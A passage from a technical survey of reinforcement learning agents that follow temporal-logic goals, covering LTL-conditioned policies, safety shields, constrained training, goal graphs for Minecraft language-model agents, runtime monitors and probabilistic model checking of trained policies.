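The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying digital circuits, merges clauses that differ in a single proposition. The first two differ only in b and become a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d. The last two become a ∧ ¬c ∧ d. These results differ only in d, so they merge into a ∧ ¬c. The algorithm can also ignore sets that never occur. If the agent cannot be in regions A and B at once, "in region A and not in region B" can be shortened to "in region A".

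The minimised formula is a list of clauses joined by "or", each of which joins propositions or their negations by "and". The encoder has the same structure:

z = f_∨( Σ f_∧( Σ e ) )

Every proposition has a learned vector e, and a negated proposition first passes through an extra learned layer. The inner sum adds the vectors within a clause and the outer sum adds the clauses, while f_∧ and f_∨ are small learned transformations. Since sums don't depend on order, a ∧ b and b ∧ a get the same code. The policy can also reuse what it learned about a and b separately when it first encounters a ∧ b.

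An attention mechanism then adds information about later subgoals. It scores every step in the list against the current one and mixes in more information from steps with higher scores. Before converting the scores to weights, it subtracts m·(i − 1) from the score of step i, so distant steps normally get less weight. Jackermeier and colleagues used m = 0.5 in their environment with coloured zones, which gives the second step about 61% of the first step's weight if their learned scores are equal. In their warehouse environment they used m = 5, which reduces this to 0.7%, so the policy can look ahead there only if the learned scores offset the subtraction.

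During training, the agent receives random lists of at most two steps, as well as tasks such as staying in a zone for 60 time steps. It earns 1 for completing the list and −1 if it makes the current avoid formula true. The tasks get harder as its success rate rises. Training also produces a value function, which estimates the return from a given state for a given list. Because violations count negatively and late successes count for less, a correct value is never higher than the probability of success.

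When someone enters a new formula, the program computes the value of every accepting run from the current state and gives the policy the run with the highest value. It repeats this choice whenever the automaton changes state. If the agent enters red by accident while heading for green, the program can switch to the run that goes through red. The program has to build the automaton only once per formula, which took about 0.4 seconds for formulas in the warehouse. In the worst case, though, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

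### Looking ahead or taking one subgoal at a time

Suppose an agent has to make proposition *a* true and then proposition *b*. The nearest place to achieve *a* is a room that locks behind anyone who enters, and *b* can only be achieved outside. A policy that receives only the current subgoal will enter the room, achieve *a*, and never achieve *b*. Researchers call this behaviour myopic. A policy that also receives *b* can learn to achieve *a* somewhere else.

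Jackermeier and colleagues built a similar trap into a test environment. A robot moves among red, yellow, green and purple zones, and when it first enters purple, every green zone disappears for the rest of the episode. For the formula F((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green), the robot should therefore choose red. StructLTL satisfied the formula in 95% of episodes and DeepLTL in 77%, although DeepLTL's results varied greatly between training runs. GenZ-LTL satisfied it in 49%, about the rate expected of an agent that goes to whichever of purple or red is easier to reach.

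A short-sighted policy often still reaches its goal but takes longer, like the one that always goes to the nearest coffee machine. The agent can also make some choices that seem to require planning without knowing the later steps. For example, if it can finish at either green or yellow but must never touch blue, it only has to compare two current subgoals. GenZ-LTL chooses the subgoal for which the expected reward minus a weighted estimate of constraint violation is highest.

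Guo and colleagues argue that their method generalises better because it is myopic. Ten possible subgoals make 100 lists of two and a trillion lists of twelve, so a policy that reads whole lists will constantly be given ones it has not trained on, whereas a policy that reads one subgoal at a time can train on all ten. Looking ahead also helps little if the agent cannot yet see where the later subgoals are. When Guo and colleagues hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL still had a higher success rate and fewer violations than DeepLTL.

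In the main experiments, the agents moved around a grid of letters or among coloured zones that never disappeared. On the four longest formulas in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of episodes and violated the formula in 1%, compared with 87% and 3% for DeepLTL. LTL2Action's success rates on these formulas ranged from 3% to 36%. The difference in safety was larger on endless tasks, which were tested in episodes ten times as long as those in training. In the zone environment, DeepLTL broke a "never enter this colour" condition in 13% to 39% of these episodes, depending on the formula, compared with 3% to 7% for GenZ-LTL. With a four-legged robot, which also had to avoid falling over, GenZ-LTL's success rate averaged above 90%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 9% of episodes on the easier formulas and in none on the harder ones.

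Jackermeier and colleagues later compared all four methods. The table gives averages of their published success rates on tasks that end.

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, look-ahead needed (3) | 33% | 85% | 55% | 93% |
| Zones, other tasks (5) | 59% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Warehouse, complex combinations of propositions (5) | 27% | 60% | 61% | 92% |
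| Warehouse, other tasks (5) | 56% | 94% | 89% | 94% |

In the warehouse, the agent picks up crates and vases and carries them between regions. A typical task is to bring a crate to region B without putting it down on the way. GenZ-LTL could not use its simplified observations there, because "carrying a vase" and "in region A" don't come from identical sensors that a program could merge.

Each team's test environment suits its own method. In Guo and colleagues' zones, nothing the robot does can make a later subgoal impossible, so looking ahead could only save time. In the environment with the disappearing zones, a myopic policy will fail some tasks. On the five zone tasks that didn't need look-ahead, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL were equally successful, and GenZ-LTL was usually faster.

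GenZ-LTL's advantage over DeepLTL also cannot all come from taking one subgoal at a time, since it has simpler observations and a safety constraint. When Jackermeier and colleagues removed the simplified observations, GenZ-LTL's average on the five ordinary zone tasks fell from 96% to 91%, about the same as DeepLTL's. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with a forbidden zone between the robot and its target. Without the simplified observations, GenZ-LTL still committed fewer violations than DeepLTL, which suggests the constraint helps too. The constraint and the simplified observations don't seem to require a myopic policy, so a method could combine them with look-ahead.

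An agent needs to take later subgoals into account if it can do something irreversible on the way to the current one, such as using up materials, locking a door or breaking something. Considering one subgoal at a time is enough for a robot that visits rooms with open doors.

### Where generalisation fails

The aim is a policy that can follow any formula, but success depends on how a new formula differs from the training goals. Longer formulas are harder for all the methods. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on lists of two steps, then tested them on nested formulas of the form F(ψ₁ ∧ F(ψ₂ ∧ …)) with up to 12 levels. StructLTL did better than DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL without simplified observations, but success rates still fell as the formulas grew. Some of this decline is inevitable even if every step is familiar, because an agent that has a 97% chance of completing each subgoal has only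 a 69% chance of completing twelve in a row.

Formulas that require the agent to avoid more things are also harder to satisfy. Using an earlier version of the method, Jackermeier and colleagues trained an agent to move a white king around a chessboard with five black pieces. A proposition such as "queen" is true on every square that the queen occupies or attacks, so several propositions are often true at once. The success rates of all the methods fell as the number of pieces the king had to avoid rose from one to five.

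The same experiments showed that training can be unreliable. On one set of endless tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 40% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across five training runs. Two perfect runs and three complete failures would produce the same figures. The early version of StructLTL averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so it probably also failed badly in at least one run.

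New combinations of familiar propositions show the clearest benefit of Boolean formulas. In the warehouse, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on combinations of at most two propositions and tested them on three:

| New task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a crate and a vase in region A | 78% | 77% | 97% |
| Hold both in region A, then put both down there | 4% | 59% | 96% |
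| Hold both at the door, then put both down there | 12% | 45% | 77% |

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each set of propositions, so what it learns about {crate, region A} and {vase, region A} doesn't carry over to {crate, vase, region A}. StructLTL builds the new combination from parts it already has. In the last row, this works better on some tasks than others, even when the tasks differ only in the location.

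New propositions are harder to handle. LTL2Action, DeepLTL and StructLTL all learn a code for each proposition, so they have no code for a colour that first appears after training. GenZ-LTL can handle new colours because it turns them into "reach" and "avoid" distances. Its success rate was 96% with the four colours used in training and 93% with ten. This works only if the new proposition comes from the same kind of sensor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a condition on the robot's speed would require more training.

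These experiments also use correct labels and test new formulas in nearly the same environments as in training. They therefore cannot show whether a policy is following the instruction or pursuing something that usually coincides with it.

### Targets the agent cannot reach

A person who can enter any formula can also enter one that is wholly or partly impossible to satisfy. Guo and colleagues tested the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in an environment where zones never overlap. The agent can never be in blue and green at once, so it can satisfy the formula only by going to magenta. When the blue and green zones were placed closer to the agent, the value functions usually selected "blue and green" as the first subgoal. Agents trained with the earlier methods then got stuck because they had no way to abandon that subgoal.

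GenZ-LTL uses a time limit:

(1 + ε) · μ

where μ is the largest number of steps that any subgoal took at the end of training, and ε adds some slack. When the time runs out, the program crosses the subgoal off and chooses the best of the others. The switch cannot break the formula, provided that the agent kept away from yellow during the failed attempt. If no subgoals are left, the agent reports failure. This doesn't prove that the formula was impossible, since an earlier subgoal may have led the agent into a locked room.

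StructLTL avoids the blue-and-green trap differently. It requires a list of all the sets of propositions that can occur, which wouldn't include {blue, green}. Someone has to know these sets in advance, and the list can't reflect changes during an episode. For example, "green" is a possible label in the environment with the purple zones, but the robot can no longer reach green once it has entered purple.

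Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguishes between permanently and temporarily infeasible targets. The agents use a generative model to propose target states, then plan how to reach them. The model can propose a state that looks plausible but doesn't exist, or one that the agent cannot reach from where it is. Zhao found that most such agents pursue these targets without checking whether they are feasible, which the thesis calls delusional planning.

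*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) also describes the remedy, which is a second network that estimates whether a target is feasible. It learns from the agent's experience and from the targets that the model proposes, and designers can add it without changing the agent or the model. The proposed targets matter because hindsight relabelling uses only targets that the agent has reached, and a network trained on those alone would never see one it should reject. Zhao and colleagues report far fewer delusional behaviours and better performance in controlled experiments with several kinds of planning agents.

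A feasibility estimator could save GenZ-LTL the time it spends on hopeless subgoals, and could let the agent reconsider a subgoal if circumstances change, such as when someone unlocks the door. But its mistakes would matter more here than in a planning agent, which can try another target if it wrongly rejects one that its own model generated. An agent that wrongly rejects a subgoal from the designer's formula may give up on a task that it could have completed. If the estimator correctly rejects a subgoal and the formula leaves no alternative, the agent should report that it cannot satisfy the formula rather than pursue a target that nobody asked for.

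## Blocking actions that would break the goal model

A shield checks every action the agent is about to take and blocks those that could break a stated condition, whereas GenZ-LTL's safety constraint only shapes training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning from research on verifying software and hardware.

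### How to build a shield

Shields enforce safety conditions, which are conditions whose violation always shows up in a finite part of the trace. G ¬lava is one, because the first step onto lava breaks it for good. Blocking only that last step can come too late, though. A car that is heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The shield therefore needs a model of what the environment might do next. Alshiekh and colleagues build it as follows:

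1. **Translate the condition.** A program turns the formula into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as the condition fails.
2. **Write an abstract model.** This is a finite-state machine of what the environment can do after each action. It may leave out everything irrelevant to safety, and it needs no probabilities, but it must include every possible outcome.
3. **Combine them into a game.** Each game state pairs an automaton state with a model state. The environment picks any outcome that the model allows, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
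4. **Solve the game.** The program starts with all safe game states and deletes those where the agent might have no action that keeps it in the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever.
5. **Block actions.** The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

Suppose three squares of ice slope down to the lava, and an agent that steps onto the ice slides to the bottom. The first round of deletions removes the lowest ice square, the second the middle one, and the third the top one. The shield therefore blocks the step onto the ice. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the time to build and solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states.

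Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never run dry or fill up completely. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The method derives this limit from the game, which has 602 states; the condition does not specify it.

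### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from the same solution of the game, so they are equally safe, but they can affect learning differently. In the experiments of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents with preemptive shields outperformed those with post-posed ones.

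With a shield during training, the agent can explore at random without touching lava. If it chooses "forward" into the lava and a post-posed shield makes it turn left instead, the training program can either record a penalty for "forward" or credit "forward" with the reward that followed the left turn. In the second case, both actions get the same Q-value at that spot, and the network may choose "forward" every time. This does no harm until someone switches the shield off. A preemptive shield has a similar drawback, because the network never tries the blocked actions and its Q-values for them are meaningless. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training even when they use penalties, since a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

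A designer can also add a post-posed shield to a finished policy, which doesn't have to know about it.

In one experiment, a deep Q-network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. With the shield, the car never crashed and the agent learned faster. Without it, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made sure a submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about as well as it did without the shield. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator.

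### What the guarantee assumes

A shield of this kind guarantees that every trace satisfies the safety condition, during training and afterwards, whatever the policy tries to do. This holds under three assumptions:

- The abstract model includes everything the environment can do.
- The labels are correct.
- The agent starts in the winning region, so it always has at least one safe action.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model.

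The abstract model serves as the domain assumptions, D, in the KAOS condition. If the tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make it overflow. In the published construction, the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something that the model excludes, so the shield allows every action from then on. A designer might prefer the shield to halt the agent or call for help then.

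A label error can make the shield fail just as easily. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses this by giving the shield the sensor's probabilities instead of true or false labels. The shield then makes risky actions less likely rather than forbidding them.

The third assumption also fails if a moving obstacle can corner the agent from its starting square, because the starting state then lies outside the winning region and no shield can guarantee safety.

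### Why shields cannot make an agent arrive

A shield works well for "never" goals because a violation requires a particular action, or a failure to act in time, and the shield can intervene at that point. With F target (eventually reach the target), the shield never has an action to block. An agent that has turned in circles for 200 steps hasn't violated the goal, because it could still set off on step 201.

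A shield can keep an agent from reaching its goal. If a policy has finished training and its route to the target crosses lava, the shield can turn the agent left and the policy can turn it back, repeatedly, until the episode ends. The agent never reaches the target, although its trace satisfies G ¬lava (never enter lava).

Adding a deadline, such as "reach the target within 300 steps", makes reaching the target a safety condition, because any failure can be observed by step 300. A shield could enforce the deadline by blocking any action after which the agent might no longer arrive in time. But the shield's model would then need to include the keys, the doors and the distances between them, and with little time left the shield would determine the agent's route.

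### Allowing a little risk

When outcomes are random, a classical shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventually causing a violation, which can rule out most actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead calculate each action's risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

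Suppose an agent near some lava has three actions, and the designer sets a threshold of 0.05:

| Risk of reaching lava | Classical shield | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0.04 | Blocked | Allowed |
| 0.10 | Blocked | Blocked |

A fixed threshold has a practical problem. If the safest action has a risk of 0.06, the shield blocks everything and the agent is stuck. Jansen and colleagues therefore use a relative rule, which allows an action if

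δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk available)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes. In the example, however, the lowest risk is 0, so any δ above 0 blocks the 0.04 action as well.

Neither rule limits the risk of the whole episode. An agent that takes a fresh 0.04 risk at every step has a 50% chance of touching lava after 17 steps. After 300 steps the chance is

1 − 0.96³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999995

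Even a risk of 0.001 per step adds up to a total risk of 26%. To keep the total under 5%, the risk per step would have to stay below about 0.00017.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough to set a limit for the whole episode and have the shield track how much of it the agent has used. With a limit of 0.05, such a shield would let the agent take one 0.04 action and then make it play safe. In a version of the paper's example, chance sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has a safe exit and an exit into lava. The probability of ending in lava is limited to 50%. A policy that takes the lava exit only in room A, or only in room B, is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always ends in lava.

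The shield's decisions depend only on the room the agent is in. If it allows the lava exit in both rooms, it permits the third policy, which exceeds the limit. If it blocks the exit in either room, it interferes with a policy within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable policies. Tracking the risk used so far allows the exit in both rooms, because each exit by itself uses exactly 50%.

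Their own solution starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent tried, provided that the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. Choices added early can rule out later ones. The shields become much more permissive without losing the guarantee, but this may take a large number of recorded choices.

### Penalties and constraints

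Constrained optimisation builds the condition into training rather than checking each action. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[return], subject to E[violations per episode] ≤ d

A common method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation, and raises λ while the average number of violations exceeds a limit d. It needs no model of the environment, so it also works with camera images. But the agent has to commit violations to learn from them, and because the limit applies to an average, individual episodes can still exceed it.

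A limit on the average chance of touching lava still lets the agent take risks. In the earlier example, the agent chose between a 20-step route with a 5% chance of touching lava (return about 0.78) and a safe 60-step route (about 0.55). With d = 0.02, the best policy takes the dangerous route in 40% of episodes, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A shield for G ¬lava would block that route every time. With a fixed penalty instead of a limit, the agent would always take the dangerous route if the penalty was below about 4.6, and never if it was higher. GenZ-LTL's constraint is stricter because it applies to each state, but its agents still broke it occasionally.

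Fixed penalties have given mixed results. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on tasks such as cruise control, and found that higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. In a grid world with walls and bombs, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a large penalty kept an unshielded agent from reaching the highest reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded one with ordinary penalties both reached it.

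Jansen and colleagues measured both violations and reward in PAC-MAN. All agents lost 500 points when a ghost caught them, so the unshielded agents had only that penalty to learn from. The figures are averages over 300 training episodes.

| Board | Caught, penalty only | Caught, with shield | Score, penalty only | Score, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
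| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

On the largest board, the shield helped the agent survive longer and collect many more dots, but the ghosts still caught it almost every time. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which Jansen and colleagues say is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. They also loosened the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress. The learning agent was simple, using three hand-picked features instead of a deep network. A method that adjusts λ might have done better than a fixed penalty of 500.

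### Continuous state spaces

A grid can represent a game with a finite number of states, but the speed and angle of an aircraft can take infinitely many values. The usual solution is to divide the range of values into cells. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) does this for an aircraft and allows only actions that keep the aircraft within a set of feasible cells. The number of cells rises quickly with the number of variables. With ten cells per variable, four variables give 10,000 cells and twelve give a trillion.

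Much recent work tries to do without a complete model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the true transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small set of states known to be fairly safe and enlarges it as data comes in, using separate data to certify each enlargement. An agent in the initial set must stay there with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, so the risk can again add up over a long episode.

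Other shields learn while the agent trains. *ProSh* (2025) has a version for continuous spaces that trains a backup policy, with its own value network, alongside the main policy, so its protection depends partly on how well those networks have learned. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield's model from the agent's own experience and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. To judge an unfamiliar action, the shield needs data that the agent can only collect by trying it.

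### Goal-Oriented Graphs for language-model agents

Some newer agents use a language model to decide what to do. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, give such an agent a relative of the Goal Net, in which each node is a goal and arrows lead from it to the goals that must come first. They tested it in the game Minecraft, where a player has to make simple tools before better ones. The system works as follows:

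1. **Extract goals.** A language model reads 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, and lists goals such as "craft planks" with the tools and materials each one needs and what it produces.
2. **Link them.** A program merges duplicates and adds an arrow wherever one goal produces what another needs. The finished graph has 703 goals and 1,653 arrows.
3. **Retrieve the relevant part.** For a task such as "craft a diamond axe", the program finds the three goals with the most similar names, and a language model picks one. The program then follows the arrows through all the prerequisites and adds up the materials.
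4. **Plan and act.** The language model receives the prerequisites and the list of materials in its prompt and writes a plan. STEVE-1, an existing model that turns short instructions into keyboard and mouse input, carries it out. If an item is missing, the language model plans again.

The agent receives the graph in its prompt and is not trained on it by reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates for five of the seven task groups, using Llama 3.2 Vision as the language model and 30 runs per task.

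| Tasks | No graph | Graph of facts (GraphRAG) | Graph of recipes only | Goal-Oriented Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 84% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Stone | 57% | 38% | 47% | 80% |
| Iron | 20% | 19% | 54% | 74% |
| Gold | 8% | 0% | 6% | 72% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

With Gemma 3, another language model, the success rate on diamond tasks was only 32%, although the best alternative reached 12%. The two models date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model may need less help.

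Much of the benefit seems to come from arithmetic. When Leung and colleagues gave the language models only the list of materials, at least 95% of the plans could have achieved the task. Without the list, at most 37% could have, even when the models received the goals and their prerequisites. The researchers judged these plans against the same graph that helped produce them, so this test could not reveal errors in the graph, whereas the success rates in the game could.

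A prompt doesn't force the language model to follow the order of the goals. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes a stricter option, a hard gate that checks each proposed action against the graph and rejects it if a prerequisite is missing. The paper reports no test of the gate. It would work like a post-posed shield for the order of steps, with the same limits. It could stop the agent from mining diamonds before it has an iron pickaxe, but could not make it mine them once it has one.

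The gate would also enforce the graph's mistakes. A missing arrow lets the agent act too early, and a false one can block the only route to the goal. Leung, Shen and Ye point out that a language model prone to ordering errors wrote the graph that is supposed to correct them, and they recommend expert review where the stakes are high. Even an accurate graph may leave an important order unspecified. In their example, both "stabilize the patient" and "review insurance coverage" must come before surgery, and unless someone adds a priority, the agent may review the insurance first.

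They consider the most dangerous failure to be when a language model wrongly judges that a prerequisite is satisfied. The gate then allows the action, and the record still shows goals completed in order. For important steps, they suggest requiring evidence from the environment instead of relying on the model's judgment. In Minecraft, a program can check the inventory for the pickaxe, but it can't check a prerequisite such as "the environment is safe" so directly.

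## Checking a trained policy against the goal model

Shields and gates act one step at a time, while the agent is already running. Before relying on a trained policy, a designer will also want to know how often it satisfies the goal model over whole episodes. Three kinds of check can help, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it requires | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
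| Testing with a runtime monitor | A labelling function and many episodes | Situations from the same distribution as the tests |
| Probabilistic model checking | A finite model of the environment | Every state the policy can reach in the model |
| Certificates | Equations for how the system moves, including its noise | Every state in a continuous region |

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that follows the trace while the agent acts and reports a verdict after each step. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the verdicts in terms of all possible continuations of the trace. The formula is met if they all satisfy it, broken if they all violate it, and undecided otherwise.

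Suppose the two-keys grid has lava and the agent can keep moving after it reaches the target. In the table, "Task" is the formula that requires a key, the matching door and then the target.

| True propositions | Task | ¬lava U target | G ¬lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| yellow key | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| yellow key, yellow door open | undecided | undecided | undecided |
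| yellow key, yellow door open, at target | met | met | undecided |
| yellow key, yellow door open, lava | met | met | broken |

A monitor can refute G ¬lava, but its verdict can never become "met", because however long the agent has avoided lava, it might step onto it next. A monitor can confirm F target but never refute it. No finite trace can settle F G green, so its verdict stays undecided forever. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

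A time limit solves this problem because the monitor can give a final verdict at the last step. For agents that run indefinitely, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version that splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If the agent has touched neither lava nor the target so far, G ¬lava is presumably true and F target is presumably false.

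Monitors need little computation at each step, because they only update the state of a machine built in advance and look up the verdict. But like the automata that StructLTL uses, this machine can become very large for long formulas, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025).

The monitors in *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, also use a model of the system, so they can reach a verdict sooner. If the agent steps onto ice that slopes down to lava, such a monitor could report "broken" before the agent reaches the lava.

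### How many test episodes are enough

A monitor judges single episodes, but the designer wants to know how often the policy fails. If it violates the formula in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the designer needs 299 episodes without a violation, because 0.99ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million such episodes.

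Good policies often fail such a test. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. Bad policies can also pass if the designer tests enough of them. If 20 policies each have a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A designer who picks the best of many versions should therefore test that version again on new episodes.

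The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the distribution that the agent will face later. In two keys, the room never moves, so 1,000 clean episodes give no evidence of how the agent will behave in a grid with the room at the top left. The designer has to test different situations instead of running more of the same episodes, including some where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour.

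### Model checking a neural policy

With a model of the environment, a program can calculate the failure rate instead of estimating it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that does this for neural policies:

1. **Fix the policy.** The network's weights no longer change.
2. **Build the reachable states.** Starting from the initial state, the program feeds each state to the network and reads off the chosen action. It then adds every outcome that the model allows for this action, with its probability, and repeats this for each new state.
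3. **Compute the probability.** No choices are left, so the result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker called Storm computes how likely the chain is to satisfy the formula.

Suppose the policy's action on square A leads to the target with probability 0.6, to square B with 0.3 and into lava with 0.1. Its action on B leads back to A with probability 0.8 and into lava with 0.2. If x is the probability of reaching the target without touching lava, then

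x_A = 0.6 + 0.3 · x_B

x_B = 0.8 · x_A

A designer can state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as P≥0.99(¬lava U target), which means that the agent must have at least a 99% probability of reaching the target without entering lava first. The solution for the example policy is x_A ≈ 0.79, so the policy fails this requirement.

The number of states matters, but the number of layers doesn't, because the program uses only the network's outputs. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a more recent example in the table, checked a policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget.

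| Task | States in the full model | States the policy can reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 seconds |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Failed |

Fixing the policy makes the model much smaller in the taxi task, where the agent visits only 3% of the states. It hardly reduces the number of states in the obstacle task, because the obstacles move by themselves. The agent and the two obstacles can each be on any of the 121 squares, which gives 121³ = 1,771,561 combinations. But each state now has only one action, which cut the number of transitions on a 10 × 10 grid from 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could check the policy on that grid but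 ran out of memory on the full model.

Checking a policy from every possible start in a grid with two keys would take about 113 million runs. That is the number of ways to place the agent, the keys, the target and the doors, with 90 free squares outside the room and 20 inside. Nothing in the grid is random once an episode has begun, so a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value follows a single path from each start and only has to be run once from there.

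### What model checking can reveal

The share of states in which a policy chooses an optimal action is a poor substitute for checking the policy against the formula. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, without training. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. When the task was only to complete both jobs, two networks chose an optimal action in 39% of the states and still succeeded with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

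Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed these failures because it ended with the second job.

The check also has to use the policy as it will run. Many policies output a probability for each action and choose at random using those probabilities, but the 2022 version of COOL-MC always took the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two in a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber. The probability of ever being hit by a falling object was 0 when the agent always took the most likely action and 1 when it chose at random, probably because an agent that gives every action some chance will eventually take a bad one. The more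 accurate check, with random choice, took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. If the agent will run with a shield, the program should check the policy and the shield together.

A policy can achieve the best possible result for a questionable reason. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in a model based on about 17,000 patient records. The simulated patients survived with probability 87.5%, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model. Gross then removed one input at a time from the network and recomputed the survival probability. The most important input by far was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and this approach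 might not work for patients unlike those in the model.

The bridge policy had a 3.5% chance of letting a bridge fail within 20 years, although the best possible policy would have avoided failure. Failures after year 20 didn't count in training, so the policy could have learned to neglect the bridges near the end. To test this, Gross changed the network's input so that it always showed one of the last four years. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy maintains the bridges less well near the end.

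These probabilities are only as accurate as the model. The bridge model uses invented rates of decay, and the sepsis model, based on treatment between 2001 and 2012, reduces patients' conditions to 716 typical states. The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory. A designer can work around the lack of memory by adding the relevant history to the state, but this increases the number of states.

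### Certificates for continuous systems

A drone can be in infinitely many states, so a program cannot list them all. Instead, it can look for a certificate, a function whose existence proves that the policy satisfies the goal. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for goals such as ¬lava U target. It is a continuous function V that assigns a number to every state x and meets four conditions for a required probability p:

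- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than V(x) by at least some fixed ε > 0.

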